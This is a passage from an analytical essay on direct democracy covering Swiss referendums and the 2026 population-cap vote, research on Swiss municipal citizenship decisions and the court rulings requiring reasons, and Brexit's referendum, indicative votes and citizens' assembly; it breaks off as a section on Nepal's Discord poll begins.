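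Between 1848 and 1900, the government won only 30 percent of optional referendums, as conservatives used the newly introduced votes to block the liberal majority's laws. The liberals responded by giving the conservatives a seat in the cabinet, and later majorities admitted other parties that had shown they could win referendums. The four largest parties have shared power almost without interruption since 1959. Between 1961 and 2020, the government won 68 percent of optional referendums. This history fits Kübler's explanation, though much else about Switzerland changed over the same century.

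### The vote on voting faster

In 2000, Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have made the procedure much faster by requiring a vote within 12 months of submission. Karl Schweri, the head of the Denner supermarket chain, sponsored it. Swissinfo's *Attempts to speed up direct democracy rejected* reports that 70 percent of voters and every canton opposed it.

The complaint behind the initiative was reasonable, since an earlier one on health insurance had waited nine years for a vote. Parliament had responded in 1997 by setting a maximum of 39 months. Schweri thought this was still too long, and his supporters argued that the public loses interest if the vote is slow to come. The Swiss People's Party, the only governing party on his side, added that 12 months was plenty of time because the authorities could start preparing before the sponsors handed in their signatures.

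Opponents granted that the authorities could organise a vote in 12 months, but objected that politicians would have too little time to consider the issue seriously and write counter-proposals. Under the present rules the government alone has 18 months to prepare a counter-proposal, so a 12-month limit would have made the usual bargain very hard to reach. More initiatives would probably have gone to a vote in their original form, and most would have failed.

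The result suggests that people who vote often can still want a process that makes them wait. It is not very strong evidence, because Swiss voters reject about nine initiatives in ten and most of the political establishment opposed this one.

### The population cap of 2026

The initiative "No to a Switzerland of 10 million!" shows how the procedure works on a question that raised strong feelings. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which won 27.9 percent of the vote in the 2023 election, proposed it.

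| Stage | Legal limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellery checks the text | | 20 June 2023 |
| Sponsors submit signatures | 18 months to collect | 3 April 2024 |
| Chancellery confirms 114,430 valid signatures | | 8 May 2024 |
| Government reports to parliament | one year from submission | due 3 April 2025 |
| National Council debates | | 22 and 25 September 2025 |
| Council of States debates | | 15 December 2025 |
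| Parliament recommends rejection | 30 months from submission | 19 December 2025 |
| Popular vote | ten months from parliament's final vote | 14 June 2026 |

According to the text printed in the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»*, the initiative would have capped the resident population at ten million before 2050. The population was about 9.1 million during the debate. At 9.5 million, the government and parliament would have had to take measures, especially on asylum and family reunification. If the population was still above the limit two years after first passing ten million, and Switzerland had not secured a sufficient exemption, it would have had to end its agreement with the European Union on the free movement of people.

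That last step would also have ended the other agreements in the same package, including the one on air transport, because the agreement contains what the Swiss call a guillotine clause. A committee of the National Council held hearings in May and June 2025, and its spokesman, Christian Wasserfallen, explained the clause to the full chamber. A poll that asked only whether ten million people would be too many would not have covered this. Many voters may want both a smaller population and to keep the treaties, a conflict like the one in the budget example. The debate made it harder to overlook that they might have to choose between the two.

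Parliament also considered a counter-proposal with the same population thresholds but vaguer provisions for what should happen at each. The committee rejected it by 19 votes to 6. According to the Amtliches Bulletin's *Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeits-Initiative)* (2025), the official record of the debate, Wasserfallen said that a counter-proposal would neither persuade the sponsors to withdraw their initiative nor help defeat it. He also gave a tactical reason. A counter-proposal would have delayed the vote by at least a year, and the majority wanted it held before any vote on a new package of treaties with the EU. Parliament was therefore choosing the order of the votes, which can be a source of power, as the examples of cycling majorities showed. It did so in public, and the sponsors could question the spokesman about his reasons during the debate.

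They also had a grievance from 2014, when voters narrowly accepted another of the party's initiatives, which called for immigration quotas. Parliament never introduced the quotas because most members did not want to endanger Switzerland's treaties with the EU. Wasserfallen conceded in the debate that the constitutional article had not been carried out. The party could have forced a referendum on the weak law that parliament passed instead, but did not. The 2026 text specified which treaty Switzerland would have to end and when. Jean Tschopp, who supported the committee's position, warned that this time parliament would not be able to avoid carrying out the initiative. When intermediaries soften a decision after the vote, the next sponsors have a reason to write a more rigid text, which parliament has no power to amend.

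On 14 June 2026, 54.8 percent of voters rejected the cap, which also failed to win a majority of cantons. *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million* (Lavanchy, 2026) reports a turnout of 58.9 percent, compared with an average of 48.5 percent between 2020 and 2024. The vote came nearly three years after the Chancellery checked the text and about 26 months after the sponsors submitted their signatures, so parliament used much less time than the law allowed.

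It is hard to tell whether all this changed anyone's mind. An unusually broad coalition, from the left to the main business associations, opposed the cap. According to blue News, the business federation Economiesuisse spent more than four million francs on its own campaign. In the outlet's assessment, opinion shifted only late, and the posters were not the main reason. If so, the final campaign probably influenced voters more than the parliamentary stages did, although the committee had emphasised the opponents' main argument, the loss of the treaties, nine months earlier. The sponsors lost the vote but still influenced the political agenda, as the Liberals then demanded action on asylum and the employers' association called for domestic reforms.

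On the same day, voters voted in an optional referendum on a law that made it harder to choose civilian over military service. Parliament had passed the law on 26 September 2025, less than nine months earlier. Swissinfo reports that 53 percent of voters approved it, although most cantons rejected it. The same result would have defeated a popular initiative, which also needs a majority of cantons.

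### Do Swiss voters get what they want?

The best evidence for direct democracy in Switzerland concerns what gets onto the agenda. *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy* (Wagner 2021) uses 399 survey questions about possible policy changes from 1987 to 2017 to test which groups' opinions predicted whether each change happened. Citizens used initiatives to raise subjects that were closer to the wishes of the average voter, while the subjects the government raised reflected the wishes of rich and well-educated people. But the policies Switzerland adopted were about as skewed towards the rich and educated as those in countries with few or no popular votes.

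Wagner's later research, which covers almost 50 years, is a little more favourable. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want*, the rich and educated still have more influence over Swiss policy than others do, but less than their counterparts elsewhere. They have more influence partly because parliament still writes most laws, and lobbyists work there as they do in other countries. So relying on intermediaries tilts policy towards the rich and educated in Switzerland too, and popular votes reduce this effect without removing it.

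Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016), in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, asked when popular votes make the most difference. In their model, the government decides whether to pass a law, and voters then decide whether to force a referendum. Let x be the voters' support for the law, from 0 to 1, and c the cost to them of collecting signatures and campaigning. If they do nothing, they live with a law whose distance from their wishes is 1 − x. If they block it, the distance is x, and they also pay c. They will therefore force a vote only when x + c ≤ 1 − x, or

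x ≤ (1 − c)/2.

With c at 0.5, they challenge laws with less than 25 percent support. With c at 0.35, the threshold rises to 32.5 percent. A law with 40 percent support survives in both cases, although most voters oppose it. A government that can roughly guess these numbers will not propose laws that voters would block, so voters get their way without a vote, but only when they disagree strongly enough for the government to notice.

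To test this, the researchers surveyed 1,507 voters and 431 cantonal politicians about ten policies, such as smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners, and compared the answers with the law in each of the 26 cantons. Where the government and the voters agreed, how easily citizens could force a vote made no clear difference. Where they disagreed even slightly, a canton with extensive popular rights was about 41 percentage points more likely to have the policy that the majority wanted than a canton with very limited ones. Whether a canton had voted on the subject in the past three years did not matter, which suggests that politicians were anticipating votes. The comparison cannot rule out every other difference between cantons as an explanation, although the results held up when the researchers used nineteenth-century rules to predict present-day rights.

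This mechanism needs representatives, because somebody has to anticipate how the public would vote. The test used here measures only whether the majority gets its way. Rousseau would recognise that standard, but Burke would not accept it, because a canton scores full marks even when the popular policy it adopts is a mistake.

Representatives influence the voters in turn. *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues, 2026) studied 263 federal votes between 1996 and 2026. It compared cantons where a supporter of a proposal had narrowly beaten an opponent of it for a National Council seat with cantons where the supporter had narrowly lost, since chance largely decides such races. The share of yes votes was about 8.7 percentage points higher where the supporter had won. This is a large effect for a single seat, though it may not hold for races that were not close.

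The effect was strongest where voters had few other sources of information. Representatives may help people understand complicated proposals, or voters may simply copy them, in which case a representative's mistake spreads to thousands of ballots, like the shared errors that weaken the jury theorem. The study can't separate these explanations. In either case, Swiss voters do not decide independently of the politicians they are supposed to check.

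Kübler reviews studies that compare cantons' finances. They find that governments spend less where citizens can vote on spending, which some cantons require for large items. Popular rights are also associated with lower taxes and debt, and with less redistribution of income.

### People whom the procedure did not protect

In 1959, parliament put women's suffrage to a referendum, and a large majority of the male voters rejected it. Women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, and the last canton, Appenzell Inner Rhodes, admitted them to cantonal votes only in 1991, after a court order. Parliament supported women's suffrage before the electorate did, and the need for a popular vote delayed it. The basic fault was that the people most affected had no vote, though more discussion among the men who did might have helped.

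The minaret ban of 2009 shows the limits of delay. Voters accepted an initiative to prohibit the building of minarets after it had gone through every stage of the process, even though the government and parliament had recommended rejection. The validity check did not stop it because the check covers only a short list of fundamental international rules, and the double majority protects small cantons but not religious minorities. Madison feared this kind of majority, and slowing it down does not protect a minority if the majority's opinion lasts.

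Turnout is also low, averaging 49.7 percent in the five years up to 2024. Over ten federal votes, about 20 percent of citizens take part in all of them, 20 percent in none and 60 percent in some, so the nonvoters are not always the same people. But people with less education vote much less often, partly because the subjects are complicated. According to surveys that Kübler cites, about a third of voters understand very little of the proposal they are voting on. He thinks this matters less than it might seem, because intense campaigns improve voters' knowledge, and people who follow the advice of parties they trust can usually still vote in line with their own preferences.

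Campaigns cost money, however. Economiesuisse has won 90 percent of the referendum campaigns it has led, according to a study that Wagner cites. That doesn't show that its spending sways voters, because the government has also won about 90 percent of votes on popular initiatives. A federation that mostly defended the government's side against initiatives would win about that often even if its campaigning had no effect. Money probably matters more at the start, when a group has to collect 100,000 signatures.

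### Forged signatures and cheap ones

Many committees pay for signatures, and collectors paid per signature have a reason to forge some. Forged signatures on Swiss petitions have led to calls to ban paid collection, but the Senate rejected a ban in September 2026. There is a case for that decision, because a ban would hurt new groups that lack volunteers and leave large parties with an advantage.

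Forged signatures can do only limited damage at this stage, because they help to put a question on the ballot but are not counted when the country votes. The population cap had 14,430 more valid signatures than it needed, so it would still have qualified if a smaller number had been undetected forgeries. But a few hundred forgeries would be enough to qualify a petition that barely reaches 100,000 signatures, and parliament would then spend up to two and a half years on a proposal that should never have reached it.

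On 1 September 2026, the canton of St Gallen began a trial of electronic signatures. If such a system reliably checks who is signing, it should make invented signatures rarer. It will also make real signatures cheaper to collect, which may be the larger change. In Leemann and Wasserfallen's model, cutting c from 0.35 to 0.1 would lead voters to challenge any law with less than 45 percent support. Fewer unpopular laws would survive, and more of them would go to a vote unless the government became even more careful about what it proposed.

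The legal delay before a vote on an initiative does not guarantee that parliament will examine it carefully, because parliament could have too many initiatives to consider. Voters have decided more than 40 in every decade since the 1970s. That number could double if AI made initiatives easier to draft, as Altman expects, and electronic collection made signatures easier to gather. Parliament would still have 30 months for each initiative, but its committees would have half as many hours to spend on it. The vote would go ahead even if they had missed a problem like the guillotine clause.

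Switzerland's federal record cannot show how popular votes would work without the legislative stages before them, because every initiative that reached the voters had to pass through those stages. Cantons differ in how many signatures they require and how long they allow for collecting them, but they all have elected governments and parliaments. Kübler concludes that Switzerland benefits from popular votes because its politicians learned to seek broad agreement before holding them. He also thinks Brexit is a poor test, since Britain had so little experience of referendums. A fairer comparison would keep the country and the question the same and change only who decides, which is roughly what happened when Swiss municipalities took citizenship decisions away from voters and gave them to elected councils.

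## Swiss citizenship decisions before and after they moved from voters to councils

Foreigners who want to become Swiss need the approval of the municipality where they live. In the 1990s and 2000s, they could apply only after living in Switzerland for 12 years. Federal and cantonal authorities ran background checks, municipal officials interviewed applicants about their language skills, integration and finances, and the municipality then took a final vote. In the early 1990s, local citizens cast that vote in about 79 percent of municipalities, mostly by raising their hands at an assembly. Elected councillors decided in about 20 percent.

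Court rulings that began in 2003 led about 600 Swiss municipalities to move citizenship decisions from voters to councillors. The political scientists Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) to estimate how much it matters who decides. The same towns had decided both ways and did not choose when to change, which avoids the usual problem of comparing places that also differ in other respects.

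### How citizens voted on individual applicants

Before 2003, a small number of municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Each voter first received a leaflet describing the applicants. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013), uses the leaflets and results from 2,429 such votes in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. The leaflets gave the researchers the same information that most voters had, so they could compare applicants whose descriptions differed in only one respect.

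On average, 37 percent of voters opposed an applicant, and 24 percent of applications failed. The table shows how much the share of "no" votes changed with the applicant's description, other things being equal.

| Description in the leaflet | Change in "no" votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia, not northern or western Europe | +14.6 |
| From Turkey, not northern or western Europe | +13.3 |
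| Has been unemployed | +5.6 |
| "Indistinguishable" from a Swiss citizen | −3.1 |
| Highly skilled job, not a low-skilled one | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2.1 |
| Excellent German, not just sufficient | −1.1 (could be chance) |
| "Integrated" | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Country of origin mattered far more than language or integration, which voters were legally supposed to consider. Voters' private knowledge of the applicants does not seem to explain this, because the origin penalty was just as large in bigger towns, where few voters could have known the applicants.

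Some voters may have used origin as a clue to how well an applicant had integrated. If so, other signs of integration should have helped applicants from distrusted countries most. Consistent with this, a highly skilled job reduced opposition to Yugoslav and Turkish applicants by about five points but made no difference for northern and western Europeans. Hostility also played a part. The penalty was between 3 and 10 points in the municipalities that had been friendliest to immigrants in a 1982 national vote, and between 20 and 30 points in the most hostile ones. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 40 percent of the penalty to the use of origin as a clue and 60 percent to hostility.

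In a 2008 poll, 88 percent of Swiss voters agreed that citizenship decisions should not discriminate by origin. If they meant it, many of the votes on citizenship applications were errors by the voters' own standards, and because voters shared these errors, higher turnout would not have cancelled them out. But people may give a pollster the respectable answer and vote differently in secret.

### The court requires reasons

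On 12 March 2000, the citizens of Emmen, near Lucerne, voted on 23 citizenship applications. They approved all four from Italians and refused all 16 from people from the former Yugoslavia, along with three others. Five of the rejected applicants went to court.

In July 2003, Switzerland's highest court found that the municipality of Emmen had discriminated against Yugoslav applicants for citizenship (Bundesgericht, 2003). The applicants had little in common except their origin. Voters had accepted an Italian who had lived in Switzerland since his birth in 1980, but had refused two Yugoslavs born in Lucerne in 1979 and 1981. The cantonal government had argued that the result of a free vote should stand unless someone could prove discrimination beyond doubt. The court replied that citizens who decide on an application act as an organ of the municipality and must respect basic rights, and that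 the right to vote does not include a right to an unlawful result.

On the same day, the Bundesgericht (2003) blocked a Swiss People's Party initiative to introduce ballot-box votes on citizenship in Zurich. It held that a municipality deciding on an application is applying the law to one person, not making law, so a rejected applicant is entitled to reasons. Having to give reasons helps the deciding body exclude irrelevant considerations. The applicant can then see what to contest, and a court can review the reasoning.

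A secret ballot cannot meet the duty to give reasons, because voters may have different motives and nobody records them. The court considered letting a municipal office write the reasons afterwards, but objected that the office would be guessing and that the voters would not have had to check their own thinking. An explanation that an AI system wrote after a count would have the same defects. The court also discussed removing applicants' origin, language and even names from the leaflets, but doubted that voters could then make a meaningful choice.

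Until then, most Swiss lawyers had regarded naturalisation as a political act that needed no justification, according to an official text on Fedlex (2006), the federal government's legal publication platform. One of the five judges called the decision "revolutionary", humanrights.ch (2003) reported. In its motion *Standesinitiative für die Wahrung der Volksrechte bei Einbürgerungen*, the Swiss People's Party group (SVP-Fraktion) in the parliament of St Gallen accused the court of placing itself above the people and called a duty to justify popular decisions grotesque. Rousseau would not necessarily have sided with the party, since he let representatives apply the law.

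The rulings did not abolish citizens' assemblies. In a case from the canton of Schwyz, the Bundesgericht (2004) accepted a provisional rule under which an assembly could still refuse an applicant, but only if someone moved the refusal and gave reasons. Otherwise the municipal council's recommendation counted as accepted. Assemblies there had repeatedly refused people whom no one had spoken against. The general move to councils came largely through cantonal laws, such as those Bern, Vaud and Zurich passed in 2005. The municipalities did not choose the date themselves, which matters for the comparison.

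### Naturalisation rates before and after

Hainmueller and Hangartner collected data on about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. For each year, they divided the number of ordinary naturalisations by the number of eligible foreigners, and modelled this rate as

rate = a + b + dV + error.

The constant a for each municipality accounts for anything about it that does not change, and the constant b for each year accounts for national trends. V is 1 if citizens decide and 0 if councillors do, so d is the effect of leaving the decision to citizens. For example, if the rate rises from 2 to 3.5 percent in a municipality that switches, and from 2 to 2.3 percent over the same years in municipalities that do not, the estimated effect of switching is 1.2 percentage points.

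Where voters decided, an average of 2 percent of eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. Moving the decision to councillors added 1.22 percentage points, an increase of about 60 percent. The researchers calculate that about 12,000 fewer people would have become Swiss over five years if these municipalities had not switched.

The reported 95 percent confidence interval is 44 to 79 percent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats municipalities as independent, although some cantons switched all their municipalities to councils at once.

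A better or larger pool of applicants cannot explain the initial jump. An application took three to five years to reach a vote, so the first people councillors judged had applied long before anyone knew that councillors would decide. The switching municipalities were not already becoming more generous either, because their rates moved no differently from rates elsewhere in each of the five years before the change. Foreigners married to Swiss citizens can use a separate procedure in which a federal office decides. If the economy or the public mood had caused the increase, naturalisations through that route should have risen too, but they did not change.

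A backlog of applications probably does not explain the increase, because clearing one would cause only a brief surge, and the effect grew over time. In their summary of the study, Hainmueller and Hangartner report an increase of about 50 percent in the first year and more than 100 percent in the following years. Applications may still have built up in some places after the 2003 rulings. Schwyz, for example, advised its municipalities to keep citizenship applications off assembly agendas for the time being.

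Fewer refusals may not explain the whole increase. Voters in the 44 secret-ballot municipalities refused 24 percent of applications, so approving all of them would have raised the number of successful applications by only about 32 percent, while the estimated increase in municipalities of this type was 80 percent. Voters may have been refusing many more people by 2003 than in earlier decades, or officials may have put forward applications that they would previously have held back. The 60 percent figure measures the effect of the whole change on the number of new citizens, not the share of qualified applicants whom voters had been turning away.

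The increase was almost as large, 72 percent, in municipalities where citizens had decided at assemblies. Meeting in one place was evidently not enough to protect applicants. But some assemblies voted without any discussion, so this is a poor test of deliberation.

### Prejudice or the duty to justify it

Hainmueller and Hangartner think greater tolerance among councillors is unlikely to be the main reason they approved more applicants than voters had. In their view, councillors were probably about as prejudiced as voters, but had to give reasons for a refusal, which a court could review. Applicants had no vote, so councillors seeking re-election had little to gain from approving them. If anything, accountability to voters would have pushed councillors towards the voters' prejudices, and the possibility of court review countered that pressure.

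The researchers interviewed the head secretaries of a random sample of the municipalities that had switched. Of the 37 who discussed why rates had risen, 25 said that the council's duty to justify a refusal played a major role. One said that politicians "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle". Secretaries observe these decisions closely, but they also work with the councils and may describe them too favorably.

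Applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey, whom voters had treated worst, benefited most from the switch, while southern Europeans benefited little or not at all. The change made a large difference in municipalities where many people voted for the Swiss People's Party, and almost none where few did. The researchers argue that if councillors had merely been more tolerant, acceptance rates would have risen by similar amounts everywhere. But where voters already accepted nearly everyone, even very tolerant councillors could not have accepted many more, so this pattern fits both explanations.

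The Swiss People's Party's share of council seats closely matched its share of the local vote, which suggests that councils reflected local opinion. But party membership is a rough guide to how a councillor would judge a particular family, and nobody measured the councillors' prejudices directly.

Appeals provide a more direct test of whether councillors cared about judicial review. If they did, they should have refused fewer people after a court overturned a refusal. Between 2004 and 2010, councils in the cantons of Bern and Zurich that had many successful appeals in one year had a naturalisation rate about 2.4 percentage points higher the next year. The average rate was about 6 percent. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so councillors do not seem to have been approving people just to avoid appeals.

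Where citizens still decided, successful appeals had no clear effect. The estimate, based on only 35 municipalities, was an increase of 0.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so voters could have responded as strongly as councillors did. The evidence that voters did not respond to the courts is therefore weak, although the evidence that councillors did is fairly good.

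The switch also changed both who decided and whether they had to justify a refusal, so it is unclear how much of the 60 percent increase came from each change. Municipalities that did not switch had no unusual increase around the time of the rulings, but they included both councils and assemblies, so their results do not show how having to give reasons affects citizens who continue to decide.

In a later case, the assembly of Birr refused citizenship to a married couple, partly because the wife wore a headscarf and partly because she spoke only moderate German and could answer only some questions about the constitution. The Bundesgericht let the refusal of the wife stand but overturned the refusal of the husband because it discriminated against him. If the assembly had recorded only a show of hands, without reasons, the court could not have separated the lawful reasons from the unlawful one.

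### Representatives who harm minorities

Legislatures have treated minorities badly too. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka, who pointed out in 2005 that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow racial segregation laws in the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He saw no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermines minority rights more regularly than legislatures do.

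The Swiss results provide such evidence for one kind of decision, but they do not refute his examples, which fit the researchers' explanation quite well. If applicants were safer with councillors because a court could examine their reasons for a decision, representatives who face no such court may be as dangerous to a minority as voters are.

This limits how far the result applies to ordinary legislation. In the Zurich ruling, the Bundesgericht derived the duty to give reasons from the right to be heard, and noted that this right does not extend to lawmaking. A parliament that passes a population cap does not owe each affected person a justification, so the safeguard that seems to have worked in citizenship cases would be missing. The Swiss case also provides no evidence about manipulation and little about factual error. Councils approved a higher share of applicants, but nobody tested whether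 they judged applicants' German more accurately.

Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that popular votes on whole groups would be harsher than votes on individuals, because psychologists have found that people tend to judge a person more kindly than that person's group. The 2009 minaret ban fits that expectation. But in 2008, 64 percent of Swiss voters rejected a Swiss People's Party initiative that would have allowed municipalities to bring back secret ballots on citizenship and taken away the right to appeal.

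## Votes held without a deliberative stage: Brexit and Nepal's Discord poll

A Swiss initiative reaches voters as a finished text, after parliament has had time to examine it and perhaps offer a counter-proposal. Britain reversed this order in 2016, when voters chose to leave the European Union and Parliament then spent more than three years arguing about what leaving meant. In September 2025, protesters in Nepal used a chat platform to pick a candidate for interim prime minister only about a day after the prime minister resigned.

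### What "Leave" left open

The British government's draft ballot question asked only whether the country should remain in the EU, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British elections, tested this wording and recommended naming both options, according to WiredGov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015). Parliament adopted the new wording in the European Union Referendum Act 2015. The Act's first section, *The referendum*, let the government choose any date up to the end of 2017 except two days in May.

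On 23 June 2016, 17.4 million people (51.9 percent) voted to leave the European Union and 16.1 million (48.1 percent) voted to remain. The Act did not specify the vote's legal effect, so the result was assumed to be advisory. But the government had promised to respect the outcome, which made it binding in practice, according to the research network UK in a Changing Europe.

The ballot did not define "Leave". Outside the EU, Britain could have stayed in the single market, which removes most barriers to trade but requires free movement of workers. It could have stayed in the customs union, which avoids customs checks but rules out an independent tariff policy. It could also have negotiated a looser trade deal, or left without one. In *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017), a report by the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, a witness compares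 the vote with the 2011 referendum on the voting system, in which voters chose between the existing system and one specific alternative. The committee thought the vagueness suited both campaigns, because Remain wanted the Leave proposal to look unclear and Leave did not want to be tied to a plan.

The result was so close that a particular version of leaving would have lost to Remain if one Leave voter in 25 preferred staying in the EU to that version. The referendum therefore showed that a majority preferred leaving in some form, but not that a majority preferred any one form to staying.

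### Parliament rejects every version

Theresa May's government negotiated a withdrawal deal, which the Commons rejected by 230 votes in January 2019 and by 149 in March. MPs then took control of the parliamentary timetable to hold indicative votes, which the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* describes as non-binding votes that test the will of the House on different options.

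The table's counts for 27 March come from The London Economic's report that night, and those for 1 April come from BrexitCentral's *Results of the Brexit indicative votes II*. Some of the wording changed between the two rounds.

| Option | 27 March (for–against) | 1 April (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Second referendum | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Single market with a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
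| Customs union with close single market ties | 237–307 | |
| Cancel Brexit if the alternative is no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Leave without a deal on 12 April | 160–400 | |
| Trade arrangement without a withdrawal deal | 139–422 | |
| Join Norway's trade association, without a customs union | 65–377 | |

MPs had now rejected the government's deal, leaving without a deal, and cancelling Brexit to avoid leaving without one. Each position may have made sense to the MPs who held it, but together they left delay as the only option. On 1 April, the customs union proposal would have won a majority if two MPs had switched sides.

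The voting method made it easier for MPs to reject every option. They voted yes or no on each one separately, so those hoping for a second referendum and those content to leave without a deal both had a reason to vote against the compromises. Because MPs never chose directly between two options, we cannot tell from the counts whether their preferences formed a majority cycle. A ranked ballot would have produced a winner, though MPs might not have gone on to vote it into law.

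The Speaker also decided which motions MPs voted on, selecting four of the eight proposed for the second round, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019). Leaving without a deal was proposed but not selected. Bush (2019) pointed out in *Parliament is no closer to finding a way out* that a second referendum attracted the most support but also stronger opposition than any of the proposed final outcomes.

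The deadlock ended in December 2019, when a general election gave Boris Johnson's Conservatives a majority, and Britain left the EU the following month. Parliament had kept the 2016 Leave majority from getting a version of Brexit that most MPs thought harmful, but for most of 2019 it could not agree on a better one, an example of how intermediaries can stop a bad decision more easily than they can make a good one.

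### What fifty citizens chose

Eighteen months before the indicative votes, 50 ordinary voters had worked through much the same options at the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit. Renwick, Allan and colleagues held the assembly over two weekends in Manchester and describe how they organised it in *A Considered Public Voice on Brexit* (2017). A polling company surveyed 5,000 people, of whom just over half were willing to take part and more than a thousand could attend both weekends. The organisers drew the members at random from those who could attend, to match the electorate in age, gender, ethnicity, social class, region and referendum vote. Twenty-five members had voted Leave, 22 had voted Remain, and three had not voted.

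The members spent the first weekend questioning experts with different views. An advisory board with supporters of both sides had checked the briefing papers. On the second weekend, the members discussed the options in small groups with trained facilitators and ranked them in secret ballots.

| Subject | First choices | If no special deal was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with the EU | Limited deal 19, comprehensive deal 14, single market 14, no deal 3 | Single market beat no deal, 31–19 |
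| Trade with other countries | Customs deal with an open EU border and an independent trade policy, 35 of 50 | Customs union beat no deal, 37–13 |
| EU migration | Keep free movement but use every permitted control, 26 of 50 | |

Because members ranked the options, the organisers could work out which others members would accept if they did not get their first choice. The indicative votes did not give Parliament this information. The limited trade deal had the most first choices, but the comprehensive deal narrowly led once the organisers counted lower preferences.

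Discussion changed the options as well as the votes. Members learned during the first weekend that EU law already allowed Britain to remove some migrants who could not support themselves, and the organisers then added the option of using these controls. That option won, even though the organisers had told members it would probably reduce immigration by only a few thousand people.

However, the assembly avoided part of the difficulty, because the organisers encouraged members to choose their favourite option without considering whether it was feasible. EU leaders had already refused to let Britain trade as openly as a member without a member's obligations, and nobody had shown how to combine an independent trade policy with an open border. The members were also slightly more relaxed about immigration than the public. Because academics and civil society groups ran the assembly, the government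 had no duty to respond to it. Britain later left with roughly the limited trade deal that 19 members had put first, but without the free movement that 26 had wanted to keep.

### Misinformation, bad design and regret

Critics of the referendum often conflate three claims: that voters were misinformed, that the process was badly designed, and that leaving was a mistake. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs.

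The best-known example of misleading campaigning is the Leave campaign's claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, which ignored Britain's rebate. In an extract published by Democratic Audit as *The people have spoken. Or have they?* (2016), the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for changes to British voting, proposed that somebody should intervene when campaigners mislead voters. Electoral Commission research from before the campaign, described on an LSE blog, found that voters felt under-informed about the EU and the arguments for and against membership. But Remain had plenty of opportunity to put its case. The government spent £9.3 million sending every household a leaflet that argued for staying.

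It is much harder to show that misinformation decided the result. The result would have been reversed if about 630,000 people, less than 2 percent of those who voted, had switched from Leave to Remain, so a small effect could have been enough. The citizens' assembly gives a rough idea of what better information might have done. Over the two weekends, the number of members who thought Britain had been right to vote Leave fell from 21 to 19, and the number who thought it had been wrong rose from 25 to 29. This shift is proportionally larger than the one needed to reverse the national result, but it involves so few people that it could easily be chance. Renwick and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from it about the wider public.

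The case against the design is stronger. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called the vote a "bluff call", because the government held it to close down a debate and did not want to carry out one of the two possible results. Ministers also told civil servants not to plan for a Leave victory, although officials had planned for withdrawal before the 1975 referendum on membership. In its *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017), the government rejected the view that it should have prepared for either outcome.

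Defenders reply that the process did include deliberation. The Commons had backed the referendum bill by 544 votes to 53 at its main debate, so representatives chose to put the question to voters. The government published a paper on alternatives to membership in March 2016, and the campaign lasted months. The constitutional lawyer Stephen Tierney told the committee that the referendum, though imperfect, had been a "free, fair and deliberative process". Another legal scholar, Richard Ekins, argued that it was right to ask voters because elite opinion largely favoured membership and public opinion did not. Representatives who disagree with the public on such a basic question are in a weak position to settle it alone.

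This is good evidence that the British public discussed Brexit before voting. But in months of debate about whether to leave, nobody had to decide how. Sceptical Scot (2018) reported that the Independent Commission on Referendums, a group convened by academics at University College London, recommended that a government publish a detailed plan for change before holding a referendum. If the government could not deliver that plan, a further vote might be needed, under rules Parliament had set before the first one. Clark, in *Only a second referendum can save us from Jeremy Corbyn*, suspected the commission of wanting to overturn Brexit, but agreed that referendums work best at the end of a process, as a choice between developed alternatives.

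The proposal has its own difficulties. The government opposed leaving, so it had little reason to write an attractive plan, and the Leave campaign had no power to carry one out. The terms also depended on the EU, and governments there that wanted Britain to stay might have offered poor terms if a second vote had been promised. But voters would at least have known what the Leave side was aiming for.

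In June 2026, YouGov found that 57 percent of British people thought the country had been wrong to vote to leave, while 30 percent thought it had been right. According to More in Common's *Brexit 10 Years On* (2026), four in ten people say leaving has made their daily lives worse, four times as many as say it has improved them. These polls are some evidence that the decision was an error by the voters' own standards. But the electorate has changed, as many older voters have died and younger people have joined it. People may also be judging how politicians carried out Brexit, or blaming it for other problems. And someone who voted Leave so that Parliament would control the country's laws may be poorer and still have got what they wanted.

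Regret over Brexit has not become a settled wish to reverse it. *A change of heart* (Kellner, 2026) distinguishes regretting the decision from wanting to undo it. YouGov found that 55 percent would like to rejoin the EU, but fewer would if Britain lost its former opt-outs. People are also divided over whether the referendum should have been held. In a survey reported by King's College London, 43 percent thought it had been right to hold it, down from 66 percent in 2016, and 38 percent thought it had been wrong.

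### Nepal's Discord poll

On 8 September 2025, Nepali security forces killed 19 people who were protesting against corruption and a ban on social media (Rana, 2026, *A generational change in Nepali politics*). Crowds burned government buildings the next day, and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army imposed a curfew, so the protesters could not easily meet in person.

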